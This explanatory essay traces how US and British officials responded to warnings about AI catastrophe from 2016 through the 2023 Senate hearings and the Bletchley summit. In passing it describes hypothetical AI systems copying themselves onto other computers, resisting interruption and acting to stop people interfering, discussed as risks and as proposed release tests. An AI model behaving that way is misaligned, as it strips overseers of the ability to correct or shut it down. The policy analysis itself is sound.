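# How governments took up AI catastrophic risk in 2023, and what it implies about earlier outreach

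## What happened in 2023, and why did it surprise people?

In 2023 several governments began to treat large-scale harm from artificial intelligence as a problem for public policy. Until then, mostly a small circle of researchers and philosophers had considered the idea that an AI system might cause mass deaths or escape human control. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within a year, US senators had held hearings on AI catastrophe, and President Joe Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Britain had also hosted a meeting of 28 countries, including itself and China, at Bletchley Park to agree on a statement about the danger.

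Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, had expected society to miss the danger until too late or do little about it. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on the day the Bletchley summit opened, Matthew Barnett (2023), who writes on AI forecasting, called this the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" and found it throughout researchers' stories about the future. In 2022, for instance, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had imagined a virus made with AI killing about a thousand people and an AI model hacking a large computing cluster, with the public forgetting such events as fast as it forgets an oil spill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, had argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone would know that it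 was time to act and that nobody would look foolish for acting.

One dissenter was the philosopher Stefan Schubert, who had written in 2016 about "sleepwalk bias", the habit of assuming that humanity will walk blindly into large dangers. Still, the response in late 2023 did surprise people. Barnett quotes the commentator Aaron Bergman, who guessed that five years earlier a federal response this good would have seemed to have a 1 percent chance of happening. But Bergman was guessing in hindsight, and Barnett's examples are only a handful of posts. Firmer evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit and one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, which revised its view in a strategy update. MIRI (2024) wrote that ChatGPT seemed to have widened the range of opinions people could respectably hold, that policymakers were now among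 those discussing extinction, and that meaningful regulation looked more likely than before. It still thought public opinion had a long way to go.

### Four terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the subset that involves human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future.

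US law defines existential risk and global catastrophic risk more narrowly. The definitions come from a disaster-planning statute that took effect on 23 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its examples of threats include pandemics, asteroid impacts and "emerging technologies", but not AI by name. Under the statute, existential risk covers only extinction, and a global catastrophic risk must be able to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An attack with an AI-designed pathogen that killed 100,000 people in one country would be a catastrophe by the ordinary definition but might not meet the statutory one. Researchers also count as existential a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important, which the statutory definition excludes.

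Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Some official definitions are stricter than others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that the governments at Bletchley initiated, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A model that its developer could not reliably switch off might meet only the European definition. In February 2026, the report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas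 such as autonomous operation.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Models therefore leave the category as more capable ones appear, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind much of the alarm in 2023, left it long ago.

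### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public, free of charge. |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs. |
| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee opens a series of hearings on AI with testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. |
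| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. |
| 25 July 2023 | The same subcommittee hears the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration. |
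| 2 November 2023 | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. |

ChatGPT was a modest engineering step. OpenAI (2022) had fine-tuned it from a model that finished training early that year, and the announcement listed limitations such as false answers and wordiness but did not mention catastrophe. But it let anyone talk to such a model. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) reports that the chatbot drew a million users in five days, by Altman's count, and that analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, later called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government's plan for its new testing body.

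The pause letter came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. They asked readers, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, outside audits, and tracking of powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. The leading labs did not pause. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures, while *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of the year, puts the figure at nearly 34,000. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day Bengio, who founded that Quebec research institute, signed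 it.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a much shorter statement that made no request. Its 22 words begin "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and place that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories drew most of the attention. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement is general enough to be easy to sign, and a signature reveals little about what the signer wants governments to do. But the statement made it harder for officials to dismiss the risk as something no serious scientist believed in.

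### Four levels of uptake

"Governments took AI risk seriously" can mean anything from one afternoon in a committee room to a law with penalties. It helps to grade what a government does with a concern, its uptake, in four levels:

1. Attention. Officials spend working time on the subject. The Senate hearings of May and July 2023 belong here, and a hearing commits nobody to anything.
2. Acceptance in words. A government states in its own name that the risk is real. At Bletchley the signatories acknowledged "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models.
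3. State capacity. A government hires people and builds institutions to work on the problem, as Britain did with its AI Safety Institute.
4. Binding rules. The government compels somebody outside it to act. Executive Order 14110 is the main example from 2023, because it directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers.

The Bletchley Declaration refers to problems of control but doesn't mention extinction. *On the UK Summit* complained that the declaration "neglected existential risk", though it still counted the event a success. A government can therefore acknowledge catastrophic risk without mentioning existential risk, the part that worried many researchers most.

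The British institute made loss of control one of its four testing priorities. But it had no power over what companies released, and the government described it as "not a regulator". The United States announced a similar institute the same week, inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

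The reporting duty in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) initially applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, well above what GPT-4 had needed. Developers had to tell the government about such models and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to make the models safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* made that point within days, and noted that Congress had not voted on any significant AI legislation that year. A president can also revoke an executive order at will, and President Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, as the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show.

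Governments do not have to reach the levels in order. Britain set up an institute but passed no law on frontier AI, while the White House imposed a reporting duty before it had a testing body to read the reports. Company promises, such as the safety commitments the White House obtained from leading developers in July 2023, fall short of binding rules however detailed they are, because no law compelled the companies to keep them. Only the parts of a policy that concern catastrophe count toward the grade. Biden's order also covered fraud, discrimination and jobs, which a government could regulate strictly without any view on whether AI might kill people in large numbers.

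### Who had been talking to officials

Before 2023 many AI safety researchers avoided both the public and politicians, partly because they thought the technical problem came first and partly because they expected little from governments. MIRI turned to policy and communications only in 2023, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as its top priority, ahead of the technical research it had done for two decades. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble to the May 2023 extinction statement, people could still find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. There were earlier exceptions, such as Robert Miles, who had been making videos about AI safety since 2017, and Jason Matheny, who took catastrophic risk seriously, co-chaired the task force behind a US national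 AI plan in 2016 and later founded a Washington think tank on emerging technology.

So were officials already receptive before ChatGPT, and should researchers have approached them sooner?

The speed with which governments acted in 2023 fits two explanations equally well. Officials may already have been willing to take the risk seriously, with nothing yet to prompt them to show it, or ChatGPT may have created that willingness. TIME leaned toward the second explanation, reporting that the chatbot's popularity "breathed life into a formerly-niche school of thought" and pushed policymakers to consider regulation. Barnett also thought the timing pointed to the language models themselves, more than to any special push by effective altruists, members of the philanthropic movement that had funded much AI safety work. Others objected that people from the AI safety community had put a great deal of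 work into the policies. How officials responded to the warnings they received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is better evidence of whether they were already receptive than how fast they moved afterwards.

Even if an official would have been receptive in, say, 2018, that would not prove that researchers should have approached governments then. The official might have listened but had nothing to do next, because nobody had drafted a workable rule. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when a problem, a workable proposal and political motive coincide, making action possible. Early outreach might have helped open such a window or prepare people for it, but it might also have used up goodwill before action was possible.

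The risks of starting early depend largely on the kind of outreach. Public outreach tries to persuade the public through the press, campaigns or open letters, such as the pause letter. Private briefing means explaining the risk directly to officials, legislators or their staff. Capacity building means training people, placing them in government and drafting policies before there is demand for them. A public campaign that comes too early can lead people to see an idea as a fringe cause, and that impression is hard to undo. A briefing that comes too early may waste only an hour of an official's time, though an unconvincing one could make the next appointment harder to get. Capacity building takes years, so it has to start before anyone knows whether there will be demand.

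The channels also overlap. The extinction statement was public outreach, addressed to no government in particular. But the Center for AI Safety reports that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit and said that leaders had a responsibility to take such risks seriously, even though some experts thought they would never materialise.

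## What had governments heard about AI catastrophe before 2023, and how did they respond?

Officials had heard about AI catastrophe long before ChatGPT. In 2016 the White House asked the public for written comments on AI, including how to keep it under control, and a senator questioned expert witnesses about the danger. In 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned US state governors about it. Officials mostly listened politely and then did little. But the people who were most worried had usually asked for little, or had not worked out what to ask for, so not every one of these episodes should be read as a refusal.

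### Who wrote to the White House in 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016), which advises the president on science, co-hosted public workshops on AI in the summer of 2016, including one on safety and control, and invited written comments. The White House (2016) received 161 responses and published them in September. *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2016) includes three responses from one person and prints one student's answer twice. A truck driver feared losing work to automation, and another citizen asked whether officials had seen *The Terminator*.

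Most of the organisations then working on catastrophic AI risk also wrote in, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collected extracts from their submissions. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience, responded for the Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed research on how to supervise a system when human feedback is scarce, how to keep it from resisting interruption, how to prevent it from reaching its goal by a destructive shortcut, and how to infer what people want from imperfect behaviour. The Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for such research. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers tackle the problem early instead of reacting to serious trouble later.

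In MIRI's own submission, Nate Soares wrote that researchers were worried about machines pursuing their programmed goals all too well when those goals differ from what the programmers meant, rather than about machines waking up and rebelling, as in films. He wanted more technical research, and incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other. He also wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space".

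The pessimists asked for grants, and MIRI advised against broad rules. The extracts contain no request from any of these groups for licences, reporting duties or limits on what companies could build. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closest to proposing regulation. It suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. It also told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Asking for more was possible, since one submission called on the government, before any autonomous weapons existed, to support a ban on developing, producing or using them.

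Officials also heard from people who thought the concern was misplaced. Henry Lieberman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was pleased that the government had asked scientists, but called the warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "overblown". He wrote that research into AI safety made sense but that government "should not view AI as an existential threat". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce traced fears of rogue AI to the belief that machines could become sentient, the same idea Soares had disowned.

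An official who read all of this material would have found a small group asking for research money, a larger group of scientists and businesses telling the government not to worry, and no agreed proposal for what to do if the small group was right.

### Why the report recommended so little

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, answered in October with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its technology committee gave a fair account of the fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine might design better machines, which would design better ones still, until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

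It gave two reasons. The first was that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away, which the committee took to be the consensus among private-sector experts. The covering letter went further, calling such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The committee's own evidence was a poor basis for that claim. The report cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, 24 years after the report, and a footnote put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. The committee itself called such forecasts highly uncertain.

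The committee's other reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This would also build the capacity to handle the more speculative risks.

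This argument works if the available policies are research and monitoring, which a sensible government would want anyway. It doesn't work for measures that are worthwhile only if the fears are justified, such as the 2023 reporting duty. That duty covers only the very largest training runs, so it does little for privacy or the safety of self-driving cars. Its main use is to warn the government about models that might be dangerous in new ways.

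At least one critic proposed something like this at the time. Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, argued that the public had a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, much as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He suspected that officials had played down AI's impact to avoid alarming people, but offered no evidence for this.

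MIRI, by contrast, called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It had got roughly what it asked for, which was support for long-term research and no broad new rules, though its reaction can look naive in hindsight. Other commenters held similar views on regulation. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) noted that, according to the report, they generally thought existing regulation would be enough, with changes only where necessary.

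President Barack Obama also knew the argument. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, he mentioned conversations with Musk and saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it arrived over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. Obama thought there was time to deal with the danger, as most of the experts had told his staff.

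### A senator asks about Skynet

Seven weeks after the report, on 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. In his opening statement, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he discussed economic growth, privacy and the danger of losing the lead to China. He mentioned "potential threats" but did not say that AI itself might be one.

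Cruz raised that in his questions. He asked how concerned people should be about AI in general and then, according to Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, put it another way: "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) adds that Cruz asked whether Musk was right to worry that we might be "summoning the demon". Musk had used the phrase in 2014, in an answer reproduced by The Daily Dot. He also said in that answer that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", but he did not say what the overseers should do.

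The witnesses were reassuring. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, said that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI and that nothing like Skynet was close to possible. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants". The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, guessed that general AI was "ten to a hundred years away". Yet CRA also records that all of them thought it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Horvitz's example, how to stop systems from changing their own programming, bears directly on loss of control.

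Brockman was the only witness from a group that had warned the White House about extinction, and his organisation's warning had been mild. Horvitz had told the BBC a year earlier that he "fundamentally" did not expect people to lose control of AI, according to Gizmodo. Senators therefore heard from well-qualified witnesses that there was no urgent need to worry.

Brockman's written testimony is the best record of what a safety-minded laboratory wanted from Congress. Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman* (2016), made three main requests:

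- More money for basic research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015, and Brockman cited evidence that the best level of spending on basic research for society was two to four times the actual one.
- Measurement of progress, through public competitions and through government monitoring and forecasting of the field. He thought AI was moving from systems that do one thing well to general ones, which would need new tests.
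- Early attention to safety, security and ethics. The internet's builders had added security as an afterthought, he wrote, and everybody was still paying for it. He wanted a federal subcommittee to meet companies regularly and track what they were doing.

Brockman's testimony does not mention extinction or people losing control of AI. It is a little strange that he left Musk's warning out of his prepared statement, since he represented OpenAI and Musk was then its co-chair. The Republican senator was the one who raised it. Brockman may have thought that it would sound absurd, or that it was too early to be useful. His requests make sense as preparation for dangerous AI, but a senator could have agreed with all of them without considering that AI might be dangerous.

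The rest of the hearing was about other things. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida also cited Musk, but about robots taking jobs, as Tonya Riley reported for Inverse. Moore suggested considering "star grants" to keep the country's top 100 AI researchers in universities, in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016). The witnesses treated legal liability for machines' mistakes as more pressing than general AI, and all of them wanted the government to spend more on research.

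Cruz may have made the Skynet joke because he thought the subject was silly, but a politician can also use a joke to ask a question he would feel foolish asking straight. Cruz had reason to be careful, as Gizmodo had previewed the hearing with a joke about him building a robot theme park like the one in the television series *Westworld*.

### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and a rare case in which governments should regulate before the harm instead of after it. The conversation also covered electric cars, solar power and space.

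Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, pressed him on the point. Ducey did not see what sort of regulation Musk wanted beyond slowing down, and said that policymakers do not usually get in front of innovators. Musk replied that the first step was for government to learn as much as possible about the technology, with rules to follow once it understood the problem. That was a defensible answer, and close to what the White House had already said. But it is hard to see what a governor could have done with it on returning home. No state had an agency for overseeing AI laboratories, and Musk had brought no draft bill. (Researchers tested the interest of state legislators more systematically in 2021, by emailing them about AI as an experiment.)

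In September 2018 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and regulate it. He said he had met Obama, members of Congress and the governors, but "nobody listened".

That is only partly right. Obama had mentioned Musk's concern in an interview, Cruz had quoted him to a panel of experts, and a House committee chair had quoted him again three months before the podcast. Politicians heard the warning and remembered who gave it, but they did not act on it. Musk had mainly asked them to find out more, so it is not obvious what acting on it would have involved.

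### The House hearing of 2018

The House hearing came closer to the subject than Cruz's had. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows Barbara Comstock, a Republican from Virginia, opening with Musk's line about civilisation and then asking whether general AI might develop to a point where "we will lose control over machines of our own creation". Comstock called the idea far-fetched, said such systems were decades away, and added that her constituents cared more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. But she had explicitly raised loss of control in a prepared statement, four years before ChatGPT.

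Brockman testified again, this time more frankly. He told the subcommittees that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, and that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years. He said nobody knew whether that would be enough for general AI, but "we can't confidently rule it out". He saw the core danger as rapid change, which he said might come in three ways: machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people subverting the systems, and an economy growing out of control for its own sake.

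The other witnesses disagreed. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, thought general AI unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, noticed that Persons and Brockman disagreed and asked Brockman what the government's scientists might be missing. Marc Veasey, a Democrat from Texas, asked the panel whether to worry about the worst-case scenario. Brockman said that the risks were real and that people should start thinking about them. Persons warned against basing ideas of the risk on science fiction. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said later in the hearing that her own doomsday scenario was a future without diversity among the people who build AI.

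In the most revealing exchange, Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from California, wondered aloud whether the government needed a dedicated agency for AI, then turned to Brockman, the witness most worried about general AI. "I don't think that we need to create new agencies for this," Brockman replied. He said existing agencies could set up competitions and standard tests, and the main thing was to start measuring progress.

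He may have been right to, since in 2018 nobody had much idea what such an agency would test or which systems it would cover. The government was also short of people who could have run it. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical expertise for issues like this one, then answered the question himself, calling the lack of expertise a huge problem. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it, but stopped funding the office in the 1990s.

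Foster had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, and he told the hearing that the algorithms had not changed very much since then but that the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He had stayed up late the night before to read a report on malicious uses of AI that Brockman had cited, and he told his colleagues, "it is real". A few legislators were clearly ready to take the matter seriously well before ChatGPT, but one physicist in a House of 435 members is weak evidence about the rest.

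### Signs of movement, 2021 and 2022

The official texts of the next few years are uneven. In 2018 Congress had created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its members included Jason Matheny and three of the witnesses at Cruz's hearing, Horvitz, Moore and Steve Chien of NASA. Its final report, of March 2021, runs to more than 700 pages and is mostly about keeping ahead of China. Its clearest proposal on catastrophe was a narrow one, that the United States should publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In October 2022 the Biden administration's review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The promise was easy to make because it matched existing practice, but it does show that a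 specific request could lead to a concrete commitment.

Britain went further in its public statements. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a general AI whose goals do not match those of people. It assigned its Office for AI to coordinate how departments assess long-term safety and risk, including whether they had enough technical expertise. Three months earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had published advice on extreme risks, including AI. It is hard to tell from the outside whether that advice led to the passage in the strategy.

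But the strategy was mainly about growth and investment, and the concern had little influence on the policy that followed. In July 2022 the government set out its approach to regulating AI and said it would ask regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. An official who read both documents could reasonably have concluded that ministers thought non-aligned AI deserved serious study but did not justify rules.

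The last text is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a US disaster-planning statute of December 2022. ChatGPT was out by the time the act became law but had nothing to do with it, since Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced the bill in June. Congress folded it into the annual defence bill. Peters had been the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing six years earlier. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It does not name AI and covers it only as an emerging technology.

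| Episode | Main request to officials | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Fund safety research; MIRI also advised against broad regulation | Attention |
| Senate hearing, 2016 | Fund research, measure progress, consider safety early | Attention |
| Musk and the governors, 2017 | Learn about AI, then regulate it in some way | Attention |
| House hearing, 2018 | Measure progress; no new agency | Attention |
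| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Compete with China; keep nuclear decisions in human hands | Attention |
| UK National AI Strategy, 2021 | Prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI | Acceptance in words |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Assess catastrophic risks of every kind | Acceptance in words |

Two of these grades are debatable. In 2016 the White House committee partly accepted the risk when it granted that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence. But in the same paragraph it called the risk speculative and told policymakers not to let it drive their decisions, so the lower grade seems fairer. The 2022 act could count as a binding rule because it is a law, but it binds only the government, not AI developers. It could also count as a first step towards state capacity, but an assessment that covers volcanoes and asteroids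 as well as AI provides less capacity than a staff that can test a model.

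## What did US senators say and do about AI catastrophe in 2023?

In 2023 researchers and company heads told the US Senate that AI might soon help people make biological weapons and might later escape human control. Some senators said they believed it, and two of them, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a licence. But the Senate passed no law on the subject, and in December its leaders were still promising bills without naming any.

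Most of the public discussion took place in the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both had been state attorneys general, and both thought Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Senators from both parties repeatedly cited that failure, which gave them a reason to act early on AI whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

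### Sam Altman's worst fear

The witnesses on 16 May were Altman of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who has long criticised the AI industry's claims; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Thirteen senators spoke. Blumenthal opened with a statement written by ChatGPT and read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. Hawley said that they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

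Altman asked for the kind of agency that his colleague Greg Brockman had advised the House against in 2018. He told John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that he would create an agency that licensed any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including one of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would check the results.

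Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which systems such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was an amount of computing power, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating what people believe or do and helping to create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted the licences for later systems, on the way to general AI, rather than for what existing models could do.

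Lindsey Graham of South Carolina liked the idea at once. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without permission, and he thought companies would pay attention to an agency that could put them out of business. IBM's Montgomery told him that she did not think the country needed a new agency for the technology itself. IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections.

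In the hearing's best-known exchange, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman responded by talking about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and would eliminate some jobs and create better ones.

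Altman did not correct the senator. Marcus then remarked that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Given a second chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He had been plainer earlier that year when, as The Decoder pointed out, he told an interviewer that the worst case was human extinction. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on that risk. Like Brockman in 2016, he may have judged that the word "extinction" would sound absurd in a Senate hearing.

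Only Blumenthal explicitly took extinction to mean unemployment. Most of the other senators did not address extinction. Late in the hearing, Hawley listed the harms he had noted (lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections) and asked, "Did I miss anything?" His office's account, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), puts elections and company liability in its headline. Kennedy was the exception. He asked the witnesses to assume that AI had a "berserk wing" that might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology to kill everyone, and his question drew the most specific answers of the day.

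Marcus noted towards the end that they had hardly talked about long-term risks. Altman thought it was appropriate to focus on current risks, but he wanted the senators to make time for long-term ones too.

The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause got the senators' attention but did not persuade them to support one. Hawley asked each witness about it. Marcus had signed the letter but said he supported its spirit rather than its exact terms. He mainly wanted to keep systems from being released to a hundred million people without outside review. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to for six months, but he saw no sense in a pause of fixed length. Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "Nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal compared a pause to sticking one's head in the sand.

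### Three scientists on extinction

The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three had signed the extinction statement, which had since been published, and seven companies had made their safety promises at the White House. Blumenthal had changed his tone. In his opening remarks, recorded in Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), he said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the image of an intelligent device out of control held people's attention. He accepted that the dangers might include human extinction and called the witnesses' written views on them objective and based on fact, but he still counted lost jobs among the worst nightmares.

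Amodei, the head of Anthropic, focused on biology and described a six-month study the company had done with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that this is part of what keeps people safe. Existing models, he said, could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if the trend continued, models could supply all of it within two or three years, allowing many more people to carry out large attacks. He expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, but perhaps not much longer.

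He gave the senators no figures from the study, and the forecast depended on the trend continuing. But Anthropic had already privately shown its findings to a number of US officials, and he said they all "found the results disquieting".

Amodei asked for tighter security for the chip supply chain and for the models themselves, which could be stolen. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release, some run by the government's national security experts, and funding for the science of testing. He warned that without that science, a regulator's approval would be a rubber stamp. He urged Congress to have something in place by 2025 or 2026.

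Bengio was less specific about timing. He said that he and many colleagues had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He called a five-year timeline "really worrisome" because protective measures would take longer than that. He distinguished the risk that malicious people might use such a system from the risk that it might come to act against human values without anyone intending it. He wanted licences, outside audits and a ban on systems that posed unacceptable risks, and he thought the world should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

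His most unusual request was for a network of secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI. If one of the governments stopped being democratic, the others could continue the work. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but he didn't explain how he reached that number.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had spent a decade on what he called the problem of control, or how people can forever keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. He started from the worry that Nate Soares had raised with the White House in 2016, that machines might pursue a badly chosen goal too effectively. He added that a capable enough system might act to stop people from interfering. Russell argued that the problem is worse with language models, because they learn by imitating people and nobody can tell what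 goals they have acquired in the process.

Although he warned of extinction, his written testimony was cautious about timing. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce general AI. He listed several breakthroughs the field still needed and would not predict when they would come. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

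He also admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety rule that would ban only the systems that threaten humanity. He proposed regulating behaviour that an inspector could see instead. A developer would have to withdraw a system from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, helped someone build a biological weapon or defamed a real person. Companies would then have to understand their own systems well enough to prevent such behaviour, or stop selling them. This was more usable than anything officials had heard from people worried about AI catastrophe in 2016 or 2018, although the rule would catch a dangerous system only after it had misbehaved, ideally in a test.

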